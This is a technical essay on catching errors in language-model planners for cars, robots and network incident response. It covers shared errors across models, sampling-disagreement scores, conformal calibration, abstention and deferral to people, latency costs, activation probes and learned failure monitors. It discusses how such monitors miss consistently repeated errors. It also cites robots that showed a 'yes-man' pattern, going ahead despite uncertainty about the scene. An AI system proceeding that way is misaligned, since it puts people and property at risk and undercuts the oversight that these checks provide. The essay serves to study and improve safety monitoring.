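The formula for the chance that two steps of a plan both succeed also gives the chance that two models are both wrong. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. This rises to 3.3% if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and to 4.2% if the correlation is 0.36.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports the two correlations. The study had 15 open models judge whether statements were true, and used a simple classifier to read each verdict from the model's activations. Errors correlated at 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But pairs from different families both accepted the same false statement 8.9% of the time, almost as often as pairs from the same family (9.8%). With another type of classifier,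 pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same one. Choosing a more accurate second model can therefore matter more than choosing one from another company.

Estimates of how often models share an error vary widely. When Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error in tests by Tan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among its 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

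The format probably explains much of the difference. A multiple-choice question has far fewer possible wrong answers than an open question, and one is often especially tempting. A planner that chooses from five driving actions is closer to the multiple-choice case. If only one action is right and two models both err at random, they will pick the same wrong action a quarter of the time, even without a shared misconception.

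Stronger models may share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more agreement on wrong answers between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The questions were not about traffic, but the result is a reason for caution about using one language model to check another's prediction of what a nearby car will do.

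Asking opposite questions can expose some errors that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues pair each statement with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and the tester doesn't need to know which. Using the models' text answers and correcting for a tendency to say yes, the researchers exposed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that two models had both accepted. The test can't detect errors when a model's answers are consistent with each other, as when a planner wrongly says that accelerating is safe and also denies that it is dangerous.

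### Same answer, different reasons

When a model guesses, it may arrive at the same answer for different reasons each time. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, give the example of a small DeepSeek model asked where a company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of its four answers were New York, but the reasons were incompatible. One answer was based on Smith Barney, another on a company called "Smith & Nance" and the third on the advertising firm Ogilvy.

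Their method, RACE, compares one main response with five samples. A separate language model first shortens each piece of reasoning to its essential steps. RACE then adds up four scores:

- how much the main reasoning contradicts the reasoning in the samples
- how widely the sampled answers spread
- how poorly the main reasoning predicts the sampled answers
- how many of the names in the original reasoning are missing from the shortened version

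The team tested it on seven reasoning models, mostly from 2025, with four sets of factual questions. On HotpotQA, the average AUROC across the models was 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the spread of answers alone. On a set taken from real Google searches, it was 0.76, compared with 0.70. Adding the reasoning made the result worse in one of the 28 combinations of model and question set.

These gains are modest, and Wang and colleagues did not test unanimous wrong answers separately. RACE should catch some of them, since contradictory reasons raise the score even when every answer is the same. It might have worked well on Gemini in Mehta's study, which often gave different reasoning for the same wrong answer. It could also raise false alarms, because a planner can have two good reasons to brake. RACE also needs the reasoning as text, so it is of little use if the planner outputs only an action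 number.

RACE doesn't help if the reasons are as consistent as the answers. In the highway scene, Llama described a gap of 9.70 metres as safe, apparently because it copied the sentence from a worked example in the prompt. If a planner copied that sentence into all five samples and accelerated each time, its reasoning and its answers would both be consistent across the samples. A second model given the same prompt could copy the sentence too.

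## When should a system act on an answer, ask for help or fall back?

A disagreement score prevents harm only if a program acts on it. Usually, the system carries out the planner's output if the score is at or below a threshold, and otherwise abstains and does something else. With five votes among the driving actions, a threshold on normalised entropy between 0.31 and 0.42 makes the system act on a 4–1 split but abstain on a 3–2 split. Five votes can split in only seven ways, so only a few thresholds give different results.

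Abstaining can be unsafe. In the highway scene, if a monitor blocks the command without replacing it, the car keeps its current speed, just as it would under the wrong command to idle.

### 720 false alarms an hour

A planner that makes two decisions a second makes 7,200 an hour. If nearly all of them are sound, a detector with a false positive rate of 10% raises about 720 false alarms an hour, or one every five seconds. Reducing that to one an hour would require a false positive rate of about 0.014%, well below any rate reported for the consistency checks described so far.

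One remedy is to respond only to two alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would cut them from 720 to 72 an hour. But a scene changes little in half a second, so one that triggers a false alarm will often trigger another, and the real reduction will be smaller. Waiting for the second alarm also delays the response by half a second, during which a car moving at 25 metres per second travels 12.5 metres.

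The number of false alarms a system can tolerate depends on what each one triggers. If an alarm only makes a program draw more samples, 720 an hour just use extra computation. If each alarm makes the car brake, passengers wouldn't accept that rate. A developer can therefore set a low threshold for drawing more samples and a higher one for drastic responses such as braking.

### What to do instead of acting

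Drawing more samples helps if the earlier ones disagreed by chance, but resampling until the score is acceptable gives a bad action several chances to pass. If a check passes 5% of hallucinated outputs and the planner keeps hallucinating, at least one of ten independent attempts will pass about 40% of the time ($1-0.95^{10}$). Retries therefore need a limit and, preferably, new information in the prompt.

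A robot can sometimes get that information itself. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, simulated a robot arm whose controller shifted every commanded position by a fixed amount. Their planner makes test movements, compares the results with the commands and then plans around the difference. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it completed 80% of the tasks, while four other planning methods completed at most 6%. With GPT-4o, it completed 22%, against 12% for the best of the others. Resampling wouldn't have solved this problem, because every sampled plan would assume that the arm moves to the commanded position. The samples could agree and still be wrong, so a monitor shouldn't run such tests only when samples disagree. Test movements are only an option where a wrong movement does no damage.

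Asking a person works when there is time. The household robot with the jammed shredder can wait a minute for an answer, but the car in the highway scene may have 0.9 seconds. Lin and colleagues describe a rule for such handovers, called learning to defer, that compares the expected losses of the planner and the person:

$$L_{\text{planner}}>L_{\text{person}}+c_{\text{ask}}$$

The system should ask a remote operator for help only if the planner's probability of error exceeds the operator's by more than $c_{\text{ask}}$, the penalty for asking. Suppose asking is as bad as a 5% chance of error. In thick fog, the planner is wrong 30% of the time and the operator 28%, so the planner should keep control. On a clear day at an odd junction, the planner is wrong 10% of the time and the operator 1%, so the operator should decide. A rule that asks whenever the planner's probability of error exceeds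 20% would make the wrong choice in both cases.

Help is also most useful before an irreversible step. A robot with a 30% risk of failure should ask for help before it opens the shredder. If its hand is already inside, the risk may still be 30%, but the robot should withdraw its hand. Lin and colleagues therefore suggest estimating how much each possible response would improve the outcome, instead of comparing one risk score with a threshold. Even a good score helps only if the program that chooses the action uses it, and they cite tests in which robots showed a "yes-man" pattern, going ahead despite uncertainty about the scene.

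For a car, the remaining option is usually a fallback controller, a simpler system that takes over at once. In the highway scene, the rule that the surrounding simulated drivers follow would work, because it brakes when the gap is too short. But the fallback needs its own reliable data. If the planner was uncertain because the other cars' positions were missing, a controller that relies on the same positions would have the same problem.

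### Clear, ambiguous or impossible

The right response also depends on why the samples disagree. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) uses disagreement to find unclear commands and then determines whether the robot should ask a question or decline.

The system prompts a language model 15 times for each command. Each prompt contains a different random selection of worked examples, lists the objects in the scene in a different order, and includes an instruction to consider that the goal may be ambiguous. The system then turns the objects named in the answers into vectors and uses the average distance between them as the command's score. In the paper's example, a person says "pick a block" with three blocks on the table. Three samples choose the yellow, red and blue blocks. The distances between their vectors are 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3, so the score is about 2.2.

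The researchers set the threshold at the 80th percentile of the scores for a set of clear commands, so about a fifth of clear commands score above it. For every command above the threshold, the program prompts the model to judge whether the robot can do the task. If the answer is yes, the program treats the command as ambiguous and has the model write a question for the user. Otherwise, it treats the command as infeasible.

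Park and colleagues tested this on more than 5,000 commands for cooking, cleaning and massage robots. With InstructGPT, a model from 2022, the score separated clear commands from the rest with an AUROC of 0.870, and the whole system chose the correct label out of three 71% of the time. With GPT-3.5, the figures were 0.710 and 56%. Scores based on InstructGPT's token probabilities reached AUROCs of 0.861 to 0.867, so using text alone did not reduce performance here. In a separate tabletop simulation, varying the examples and the order of the objects raised InstructGPT's AUROC from 0.762 to 0.864, and asking one question raised the success rate on ambiguous commands by 39 percentage points.

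The system can treat an ambiguous command as clear. When someone told the cooking robot to "cook something delicious", the samples converged on bacon and the score stayed below the threshold. In another failure, the model said that a cleaning robot could organise a desk, although the robot could only clean and wipe. The system also mistakes a robot's limited view for an unclear command. If the robot hasn't yet found the object it needs, it asks the user for clarification instead of looking for the object.

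### Setting the threshold with past cases

Setting the threshold at a percentile of the scores for clear commands controls how often the robot asks needless questions, but it doesn't limit errors. Conformal calibration can limit them by using past cases with known right answers to set a threshold that keeps errors within a stated rate for new cases of the same kind.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to language-model planners with a system called KnowNo. Suppose a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and the program reads the probability of each letter from the model's output. The program keeps every option with a probability at or above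 the threshold. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from ranking past cases. Suppose a developer has 19 past cases and wants the right option to stay in the set in 90% of new ones. For each past case, the developer records the probability that the model gave to the right option. The threshold is the second lowest of these 19 probabilities. If a new case is of the same kind as the old ones, the probability for its right option is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The right option drops out only if its probability takes one of the two lowest places, which happens in 2 of 20 cases, or 10%.

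With $n$ past cases and a permitted error rate $\epsilon$, the threshold is the $k$-th highest number, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Nothing in the argument requires the model's probabilities to be accurate. If they are poor, the threshold has to be low, more options stay in the set, and the robot asks more often.

Ren and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 400 labelled cases. They made it slightly stricter so that the promised success rate would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn, not just on average.

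If a task has 20 steps, a 5% error limit on each step still allows every run of the task to fail. KnowNo avoids this by treating the whole task as one case and recording the lowest probability given to the right option at any step, so that the error limit applies to the whole task.

### What the robots did

The main experiments used PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023. In one, a robot arm completed 50 trials of sorting toy food according to a person's tastes. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen picked up objects and put them away or threw them out.

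| | Sorting food | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Right plan chosen, with help | 76% | 87% |
| Task completed, with help | 74% | 76% |
| Trials in which the robot asked for help | 92% | 67% |
| Task completed if the robot never asked | 38% | 51% |

The robots met their targets for choosing a plan. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a good plan, and the calibration doesn't cover such failures. The calibration also assumes that the text describes the scene correctly and that the person gives the right answer.

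The robot asked for help in 92% of trials because the researchers had told it only some of the person's tastes, so it often could not know what the person wanted. With a simpler rule, which keeps adding the most probable options until their total probability passes a set level, the robot had to ask in every sorting trial to reach the same planning success. When the team tested GPT-3.5 on the kitchen tasks without a robot, the model was biased towards the letters D and E. It still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it had to ask in 86% of cases.

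The success rate combines tasks done with help and tasks done without it. In the kitchen, the robot acted alone in 33% of trials, and the plan was wrong in 13% of all trials. If all the wrong plans came from trials in which the robot acted alone, it was wrong in 39% of those. The published figures don't show how many of the wrong plans came from those trials, so a developer who wants to know how far to trust the robot on its own would have to count them separately.

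### Calibration from text alone

KnowNo and some later planners built on it, such as *CoFineLLM* (2025), read token probabilities, so they need grey-box access. *API Is Enough* (2024) replaces the probabilities with counts of how often each option appears in the samples. These counts take only a few values and often tie, so the method adds two finer measures of uncertainty to break ties.

On multiple-choice questions, scores from sample counts seem to work about as well as scores from token probabilities. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) compared the two on six models. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the sample-count scores had an average AUROC 1.2% higher than the token-probability scores.

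Unlike a probability, a count can be zero for the right option. Ren and colleagues tried a version based on counts from 20 answers to prompts with different examples, and in some scenes none of the 20 was right. If this happens in 10% of the calibration cases and the developer wants the right option in the set 95% of the time, the threshold has to be zero. Every option then stays in the set, so the robot always asks a person. Calibration can therefore stop a system from acting on consistent errors in familiar conditions, but only by preventing it from acting without help.

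*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies calibrated counts to instructions for delivery robots. It translates an instruction into a formula that specifies what the robot must do eventually, always or before something else. A conventional planner then turns the formula into movements. GPT-4o builds the formula one piece at a time, and the system samples it ten times for each piece. If more than one option passes the threshold, the system can put the same question to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, and keep only the options that pass for both. If more than one option remains, it asks a person.

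The researchers calibrated on 200 instructions, tested on 20 others and repeated this ten times:

| Target | Right formula, GPT-4o alone | Instructions needing a person | Right formula, with DeepSeek-V3 | Instructions needing a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.3% | 30% | 94.4% | 0% |
| 97% | 97.0% | 36% | 96.8% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 98.2% | 36.5% | 99.2% | 4% |

Both versions came close to their targets, and the second model handled most of the cases that would otherwise have gone to a person. The number of samples also mattered. With five samples instead of ten and no second model, the share of instructions that needed a person at the 95% target rose from 30% to 58%, while the success rate stayed at 95%.

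### Abstaining during a cyberattack

The most complete published example of a planner that abstains when its answers disagree comes from network security. In *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) give a planner the logs of an attack, and it proposes recovery actions one at a time, such as disconnecting a server or restoring a backup.

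Their definition of a hallucinated action is about progress. Let $T_t$ be the time still needed to finish the recovery at step $t$, assuming the best possible choices from then on. Action $a_t$ is hallucinated if it doesn't reduce the expected value of that time:

$$\mathbb{E}[T_{t+1}\mid a_0,\dots,a_t]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[T_t\mid a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}]$$

Patching a vulnerability that doesn't exist is a hallucinated action because it achieves nothing. Shutting down an unrelated server is also a hallucinated action because it makes more work. An action that speeds up the recovery but cuts off a hospital ward would not count as hallucinated, so a developer has to add a separate rule against it, which the framework allows.

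At each step, the model proposes three actions and predicts how much time would remain after each. If $T^i$ is the prediction for action $i$ and $\bar T$ is the average of the $N$ predictions, the consistency of the set is

$$\lambda=\exp\left(-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(T^i-\bar T)^2\right)$$

The value of $\lambda$ is 1 when the predictions are equal and approaches 0 as they spread. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.9 in the tests, controls how fast it falls. If $\lambda$ is above the threshold, the system chooses the action with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise, it abstains.

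Isolating a database server, blocking an address and updating the firewall are different actions, but they may be equally good. Comparing the actions would count them as inconsistent, while comparing their predicted times gives them a perfect score if the predictions are equal. However, the same model produces both the actions and the predictions, so three useless actions also get a perfect score if the model predicts the same time for each.

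The threshold in the tests was 0.9, which is stricter than it looks. Time here means the number of actions still to come:

| Predicted actions remaining | Consistency | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 11, 11, 11 | 1 | Act |
| 11, 11, 12 | 0.82 | Abstain |
| 10, 11, 12 | 0.55 | Abstain |
| 5, 60, 120 | 0 | Abstain |

If the model predicts whole numbers, the system acts only when all three numbers are the same. The third row is the paper's example of three effective actions with similar estimates, but the system would abstain at this threshold.

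After abstaining, the system gets feedback on the action it would have chosen, either from a security expert or from a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network where it can try the action safely. The system adds this feedback to the prompt, the model proposes three new actions, and the loop repeats until a set passes the consistency check or someone interrupts it. Hammar and colleagues prove that the loop eventually finds a set that passes, assuming that the model learns from feedback as an ideal statistician would and that each step has a single best action.

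### How the proof works

To choose the threshold, the researchers collected 100 sets of proposals in which the action that the system would have chosen was hallucinated. They wanted no more than 5% of such actions to pass. The calculation is the ranking argument again:

$$\lceil 101\times 0.95\rceil=96$$

so the threshold is the 96th lowest consistency among the 100 hallucinated cases. A new hallucinated case from the same source is equally likely to take any of 101 places in the ranking. It passes only if it lands above the 96th, in one of the top five places, and the chance of that is $5/101$, just under 5%.

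The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the researchers could have collected. With only 100 cases, one set in 20 would give a threshold that lets through more than about 9%. Ren and colleagues guarded against this with their stricter threshold, but the security framework doesn't.

A threshold of 0.9 could meet the 5% limit only if no more than four of the 100 hallucinated cases scored above it. Mehta's tests of search agents found a much higher rate of consistent errors, though by a looser definition, with 25 to 61% of errors coming with consistent actions. If a quarter of the calibration cases scored 1, the calculated threshold would also be 1, and the system would always abstain because no set could exceed it.

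### Recovery from 25 attacks

The tests used a fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 14B (2025) and 25 incidents from four public datasets. The system needed 12.02 actions on average to recover. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three much larger models from 2025, needed 16.21. The probability of a hallucinated action was 0.02 with abstention and 0.06 without it.

Most of the gain in speed came from other parts of the system. When the researchers removed both the predictions and the feedback, the average rose from 12 to 21 actions, which is worse than Gemini's. They didn't run the larger models inside the same loop, so we can't tell from the results whether a small model with feedback beats a large one with feedback. They also counted actions, not minutes, so the average of 12.02 doesn't include the time spent collecting feedback.

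The system requested feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary. Two tests on a virtual network are a small burden for an incident with a dozen decisions. But this is about one request for every five actions, and at that rate a car making two decisions a second would need feedback more than 1,300 times an hour.

### Five percent of what?

The proof puts an upper limit on the chance that a hallucinated action passes the check. An operator probably cares more about the share of passed actions that are hallucinated, which can be much higher or lower.

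Suppose the planner proposes 1,000 actions and 20% of them are hallucinated. If 5% of those pass, the system carries out 10 of the 200 bad actions. If 70% of the sound actions pass, it also carries out 560 of the 800 good ones. About 1.8% of the executed actions are then hallucinated (10 of 570). In general, if a share $h$ of the proposals is hallucinated, and shares $a$ and $b$ of the hallucinated and sound ones pass, the result is

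$$\frac{ha}{ha+(1-h)b}$$

The proof fixes only $a$. Here is what happens when the other two numbers change and $a$ stays at 5%:

| Proposals that are hallucinated | Sound proposals that pass | Executed actions that are hallucinated | Proposals that trigger abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 1.8% | 43% |
| 20% | 20% | 5.9% | 83% |
| 60% | 70% | 9.7% | 69% |
| 60% | 20% | 27% | 89% |

In the last row, the system meets its guarantee exactly, even though more than a quarter of the executed actions are hallucinated. A check that blocked 95% of proposals at random would also meet the guarantee, without improving the planner.

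Each method limits the error rate that its calibration cases represent:

| Method | Calibration cases | What the threshold limits |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Clear commands | How many clear commands trigger a needless question |
| Ren and colleagues | Tasks with the right option marked | How many tasks lose the right option |
| Hammar and colleagues | Hallucinated actions | How many hallucinated actions pass |

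To limit the share of executed actions that are bad, a developer needs a set of sound and hallucinated proposals in realistic proportions.

### When the conditions change

All of these limits assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. To test what happens when they don't, Sundarsingh and colleagues kept the thresholds from the delivery tasks and gave the system other kinds of instructions, such as to relay messages, answer people's questions and explore unmapped areas.

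| Target | Right formula, familiar tasks | Right formula, unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar instructions needing a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 84.5% | 6% |

At the 99% target, the failure rate rose from 0.8% to 15.5%, while the share of instructions that needed a person's help rose only from 4% to 6%. The increase in failures would have been hard to notice from the rate of help requests alone. Most of the failures occurred because the right answer was missing from the options of one or both models, and a person asked for help can choose only from the options given.

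The mix of conditions can also change without anything new appearing. Suppose a driving monitor keeps the right action in its set in 98% of daytime scenes and 68% of night scenes. If 10% of the calibration scenes were at night, the average is the promised 95%. In winter, when half the driving is at night, the average falls to 83%, even though the planner, the monitor and the roads are the same. Separate thresholds for day and night would prevent this if the developer anticipated the difference and collected enough labelled scenes of each kind.

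A different temperature, a new model version or fewer samples will also alter the scores, so the old threshold is no longer guaranteed to hold. With network attacks, attackers deliberately change their methods, and each round of the feedback loop adds text to the prompt that may not have been there in the calibration cases.

Developers can also easily overestimate the number of calibration cases, because successive moments of a drive resemble each other. The ranking argument holds only if the cases are drawn independently, or are at least interchangeable with the new one, so a developer should count each drive as one case.

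Sundarsingh and colleagues suggest a more cautious form of calibration that covers all conditions within a chosen distance of the original ones. It would leave more options in each set, so the system would ask for help more often, and someone would still have to guess how far conditions will drift. A more direct safeguard is to have people label a random sample of recent decisions, including ones the system made without asking, and recalibrate when the error rate rises.

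## What do the checks cost, and which other safeguards catch what they miss?

Drawing more samples or consulting a second model takes time, and a car keeps moving while it waits. In the highway scene from Chakraborty and colleagues, the planner's car is closing on the slower one at 5.30 metres per second, with 4.70 metres between the bumpers. Braking at 5 metres per second squared uses up 2.8 of those metres. If the car ahead holds its speed, the braking has to start within

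$$\frac{4.70-2.81}{5.30}\approx 0.36\ \text{seconds}$$

The sensor readings, the planner's answer and any check on it all have to fit into that time.

*FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time per decision for Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter driving model, from 717 to 151 milliseconds by removing repeated and unnecessary computation. The driving model in *AUGUstus* (2026) takes only 83 milliseconds in a real vehicle because it doesn't write out its reasoning. A 166-token explanation would take it about 4.5 seconds, so a check can't compare the reasons behind several answers at that speed. In *SanDRA*, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) used language models as planners in the same highway simulator. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds per decision on average, and a small Qwen3 model on a desktop computer took 0.67.

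Here is what five samples would cost if each model drew them one after another:

| Model | One decision | Five in a row | Distance covered at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUGUstus | 0.083 s | 0.42 s | 10 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, sped up | 0.151 s | 0.76 s | 19 m |
| Small Qwen3 | 0.67 s | 3.4 s | 84 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, standard | 0.717 s | 3.6 s | 90 m |
| GPT-4o | 5.56 s | 28 s | 695 m |

The hardware differs, so the rows are only roughly comparable. In the highway scene, a single answer would arrive in time in either of the top two rows, but five answers generated one after another would arrive too late in every row.

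Delay is also a problem for robot arms. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that a monitor can take so long to make a diagnosis that it fails to prevent a collision. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) drew ten samples per step in simulation but left sampling methods out of their tests on a real arm because of the delay.

Planners that respond to network attacks have more time, but they also take longer to run. The planner in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor to produce a plan with five actions. It considers three candidate actions at each step and simulates three continuations of each, and its running time grows with the product of those two numbers. Five candidates with five continuations each would take nearly an hour. Hammar and colleagues note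 that a delay of a few minutes can let ransomware encrypt more machines.

### Four ways to save time

A system can draw its samples in parallel. Hammar and colleagues found that evaluating more candidate actions took almost no extra time when they spread the work over several graphics processors. A car may not have the spare computing capacity to do this. *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that one driving model, Orion, couldn't run alongside the vehicle's other software until the researchers moved part of its work off the graphics processor.

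Early stopping saves computation rather than hardware. Suppose a planner chooses between a right and a wrong action and is wrong 10% of the time. The system draws two samples, acts if they agree, and otherwise draws three more and follows the majority. It needs 2.5 samples on average instead of five, but picks the wrong action 1.5% of the time instead of 0.9%. Early stopping also doesn't shorten the longest delay, which has to be limited in a car, because the system still needs five samples whenever the first two disagree.

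A smaller model makes each decision faster. The small Qwen3 model could answer eight times while GPT-4o answered once. A Qwen3 model fine-tuned on recorded highway drives ranked a safe action first in more than 99% of test scenes, as did a fine-tuned GPT-4o. But the samples have to come from the model that drives, because disagreement among samples measures only the uncertainty of the model that produced them.

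The last option is to check only critical moments. If 5% of moments qualify and each check takes four extra samples, the average falls from five calls per decision to 1.2. But the system has to recognise those moments, and a trigger based on the distance to the nearest car won't fire if the camera has missed that car. *AutoMoT* (2026) takes a related approach, updating a driving model's reasoning less often than its movements. This cut the delay from 117 to 37 milliseconds, but the car sometimes acts on reasoning about a slightly older scene.

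### Signals that need fewer calls

Several other signals cost less than repeated samples, but most of them need more access or labelled data:

| Signal | What it needs | Added cost | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Text | Several calls | Answers that vary | Repeated errors |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens or one call | Doubts the model can express | Confident errors |
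| Token probabilities | Grey-box access | Almost none | Close calls between options | Confident errors |
| Probe of internal states | White-box access, labelled answers | Very little | Some repeated errors | Errors unlike those in its training |
| Anomaly detector | Sensor data or internal states from normal runs | Usually little | Unfamiliar situations | Failures in familiar situations |
| Learned failure monitor | Usually white-box access, labelled runs | Very little | Runs that go steadily wrong | New kinds of failure |

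A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, built one that reads all the layers together. They tested it on three sets of questions with five open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. On four of the models, its AUROC was 0.08 to 0.10 higher than that of a score based on token probabilities. On the newest model, Llama 3.1 8B, access to the activations gave no advantage, since the probe's AUROC was 0.69 and the token-probability score's was 0.70.

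Because a probe rates each answer separately, its rating can also trigger resampling. In the same study, the system drew one alternative answer if the probe flagged the original, and abstained only if the probe flagged both. This reduced abstentions by 24.5% on average compared with abstaining at the first flag. The probe would be useful for a planner with two good routes, since the existence of one doesn't lower the other's score.

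An anomaly detector learns what normal runs look like and measures how far the current one departs from them. RC-NF, an example in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, learns how the robot and the relevant objects move in successful demonstrations. Its warning comes in under 100 milliseconds and can send the robot back to an earlier position. However, such detectors can also flag new situations that are harmless.

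### A monitor that learns from whole runs

Hide-and-Seek, built by Park and colleagues, monitors vision-language-action models for signs of failure. It is a small recurrent network that takes the robot model's activations at every step and outputs a failure score from 0 to 1. People label each robot run in the training data only as a success or a failure, because marking the exact moment of every mistake would take too long.

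This creates a difficulty. A robot that drops a carrot beside the bowl may have done everything right until then, so labelling every step of the run a failure would teach the monitor that good movements are bad. Hide-and-Seek instead compares the highest score in a failed run, $s_{\text{fail}}$, with the highest in a successful one, $s_{\text{ok}}$. Training reduces the loss

$$\max(0,\ m-s_{\text{fail}}+s_{\text{ok}})$$

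where $m$ is the margin by which the failed run should lead. A second loss finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and pushes the average after it above the average before it. The alarm threshold comes from conformal calibration on successful runs and varies over the course of a run.

The table gives balanced accuracy on tasks that were not in the training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. SAFE is an earlier monitor that labels every step of a failed run as a failure.

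| Method | OpenVLA, simulation | π0, simulation | π0.5, simulation | π0.5, real cubes | π0.5, real kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four sampling methods | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.59 | – | – |
| Best of five anomaly detectors | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| SAFE, better version | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Scores from OpenVLA's token probabilities stayed between 0.49 and 0.53. Hide-and-Seek also beat a vision-language model that watched the video (0.84 against 0.71), and it took 0.001 seconds per step instead of 2.343. It does better than ten samples with a tiny fraction of the compute, but the developer needs the model's activations and a stock of labelled failures.

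The results are weaker than they look for two reasons. For π0.5 in simulation, the lead over the best anomaly detector is smaller than the variation between training runs. The figures also average over settings that permit false alarms in 15 to 25% of successful runs, which is far too many for most machines.

Another 2026 monitor predicts what kind of failure is coming, so that the robot can choose a suitable correction. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, report up to 30% more early detections than the best competing learned method at the same false positive rate.

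### Is the alarm worth acting on?

An accurate alarm can still make matters worse if it comes too late or interrupts too many good runs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured this by saving a simulator's state throughout each run, then returning to the saved states and trying different responses. They also accounted for stopping and starting again, setting the cost of one reset at ten times that of a typical successful run.

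Two strong robot models failed on 11 to 14% of tasks. Even a detector that caught every one of these failures immediately would lose money if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs, because needless resets would cost more than the early stops saved. Disagreement among eight samples from π0.5 had a false positive rate of 2.3%, but acting on it still cost slightly more than never intervening. With these two models, no monitor was clearly better than doing nothing. With weakened models that failed more often, a monitor that used the model's internal states saved money in three of six tests.

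When an alarm triggered a short recovery movement instead of a reset, the overhead fell by a factor of 3 to 13.

Every failure in these tests was a robot running out of time, so missing a failure only wasted some steps. If a failure could break a dish or injure someone, stopping early would prevent far more harm, and a higher false positive rate would be acceptable. The timeouts also distort the detection results. Failed runs always lasted the full 220 steps, so a score that only counted steps had a perfect AUROC of 1. A published AUROC for complete runs may depend heavily on the length of the runs.

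### Checking the plan against the world

All of these signals estimate how likely the model is to be wrong. An external check instead evaluates what the command would do, so its result doesn't depend on how often or how confidently the model repeats the command.

The four plans for the jammed shredder show how a plan validator works. A developer writes down what each action requires and what it changes. Removing the paper requires that the shredder has no power. Switching off the shredder or unplugging it cuts the power, but switching off the lamp doesn't. The validator steps through each plan and tracks whether the shredder has power. It accepts both safe plans and rejects the other two at "remove the paper", including the wrong-switch plan, which had perfect scores on all four comparisons of action types.

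Temporal logic can state the same requirement as a rule about the whole run:

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{hand inside}\rightarrow\neg\,\text{power on})$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", the arrow means "implies" and $\neg$ means "not". The rule covers any plan, including ones that nobody anticipated, as long as the program can detect where the hand is and whether the power is on.

Some safeguards change a command instead of rejecting it. In *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026), a language model advises on traffic lights and a filter enforces the timing rules. If the model recommends a green phase that is too long, the filter shortens it to the maximum allowed. The filter also stops the model from skipping a phase that a waiting pedestrian needs.

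When a command's consequences are hard to write down, a system can first try the command on a digital twin, as the planner in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) does with its recovery actions. It can also use a learned predictor. *SARAD* (2026) trains a 0.6-billion-parameter language model to estimate the chance that a driving command will cause a collision, and fixed rules take over if the estimate is too high. A learned predictor is easier to build than an exact calculation, but it can be wrong too.

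### Rejecting five votes to accelerate

A time-to-collision rule is one of the simplest external checks for a car. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) instructs its language-model drivers to treat a time to collision under 2 seconds as dangerous. A program can enforce that limit directly by allowing only commands that reduce the closing speed when the time to collision in the chosen lane is below 2 seconds.

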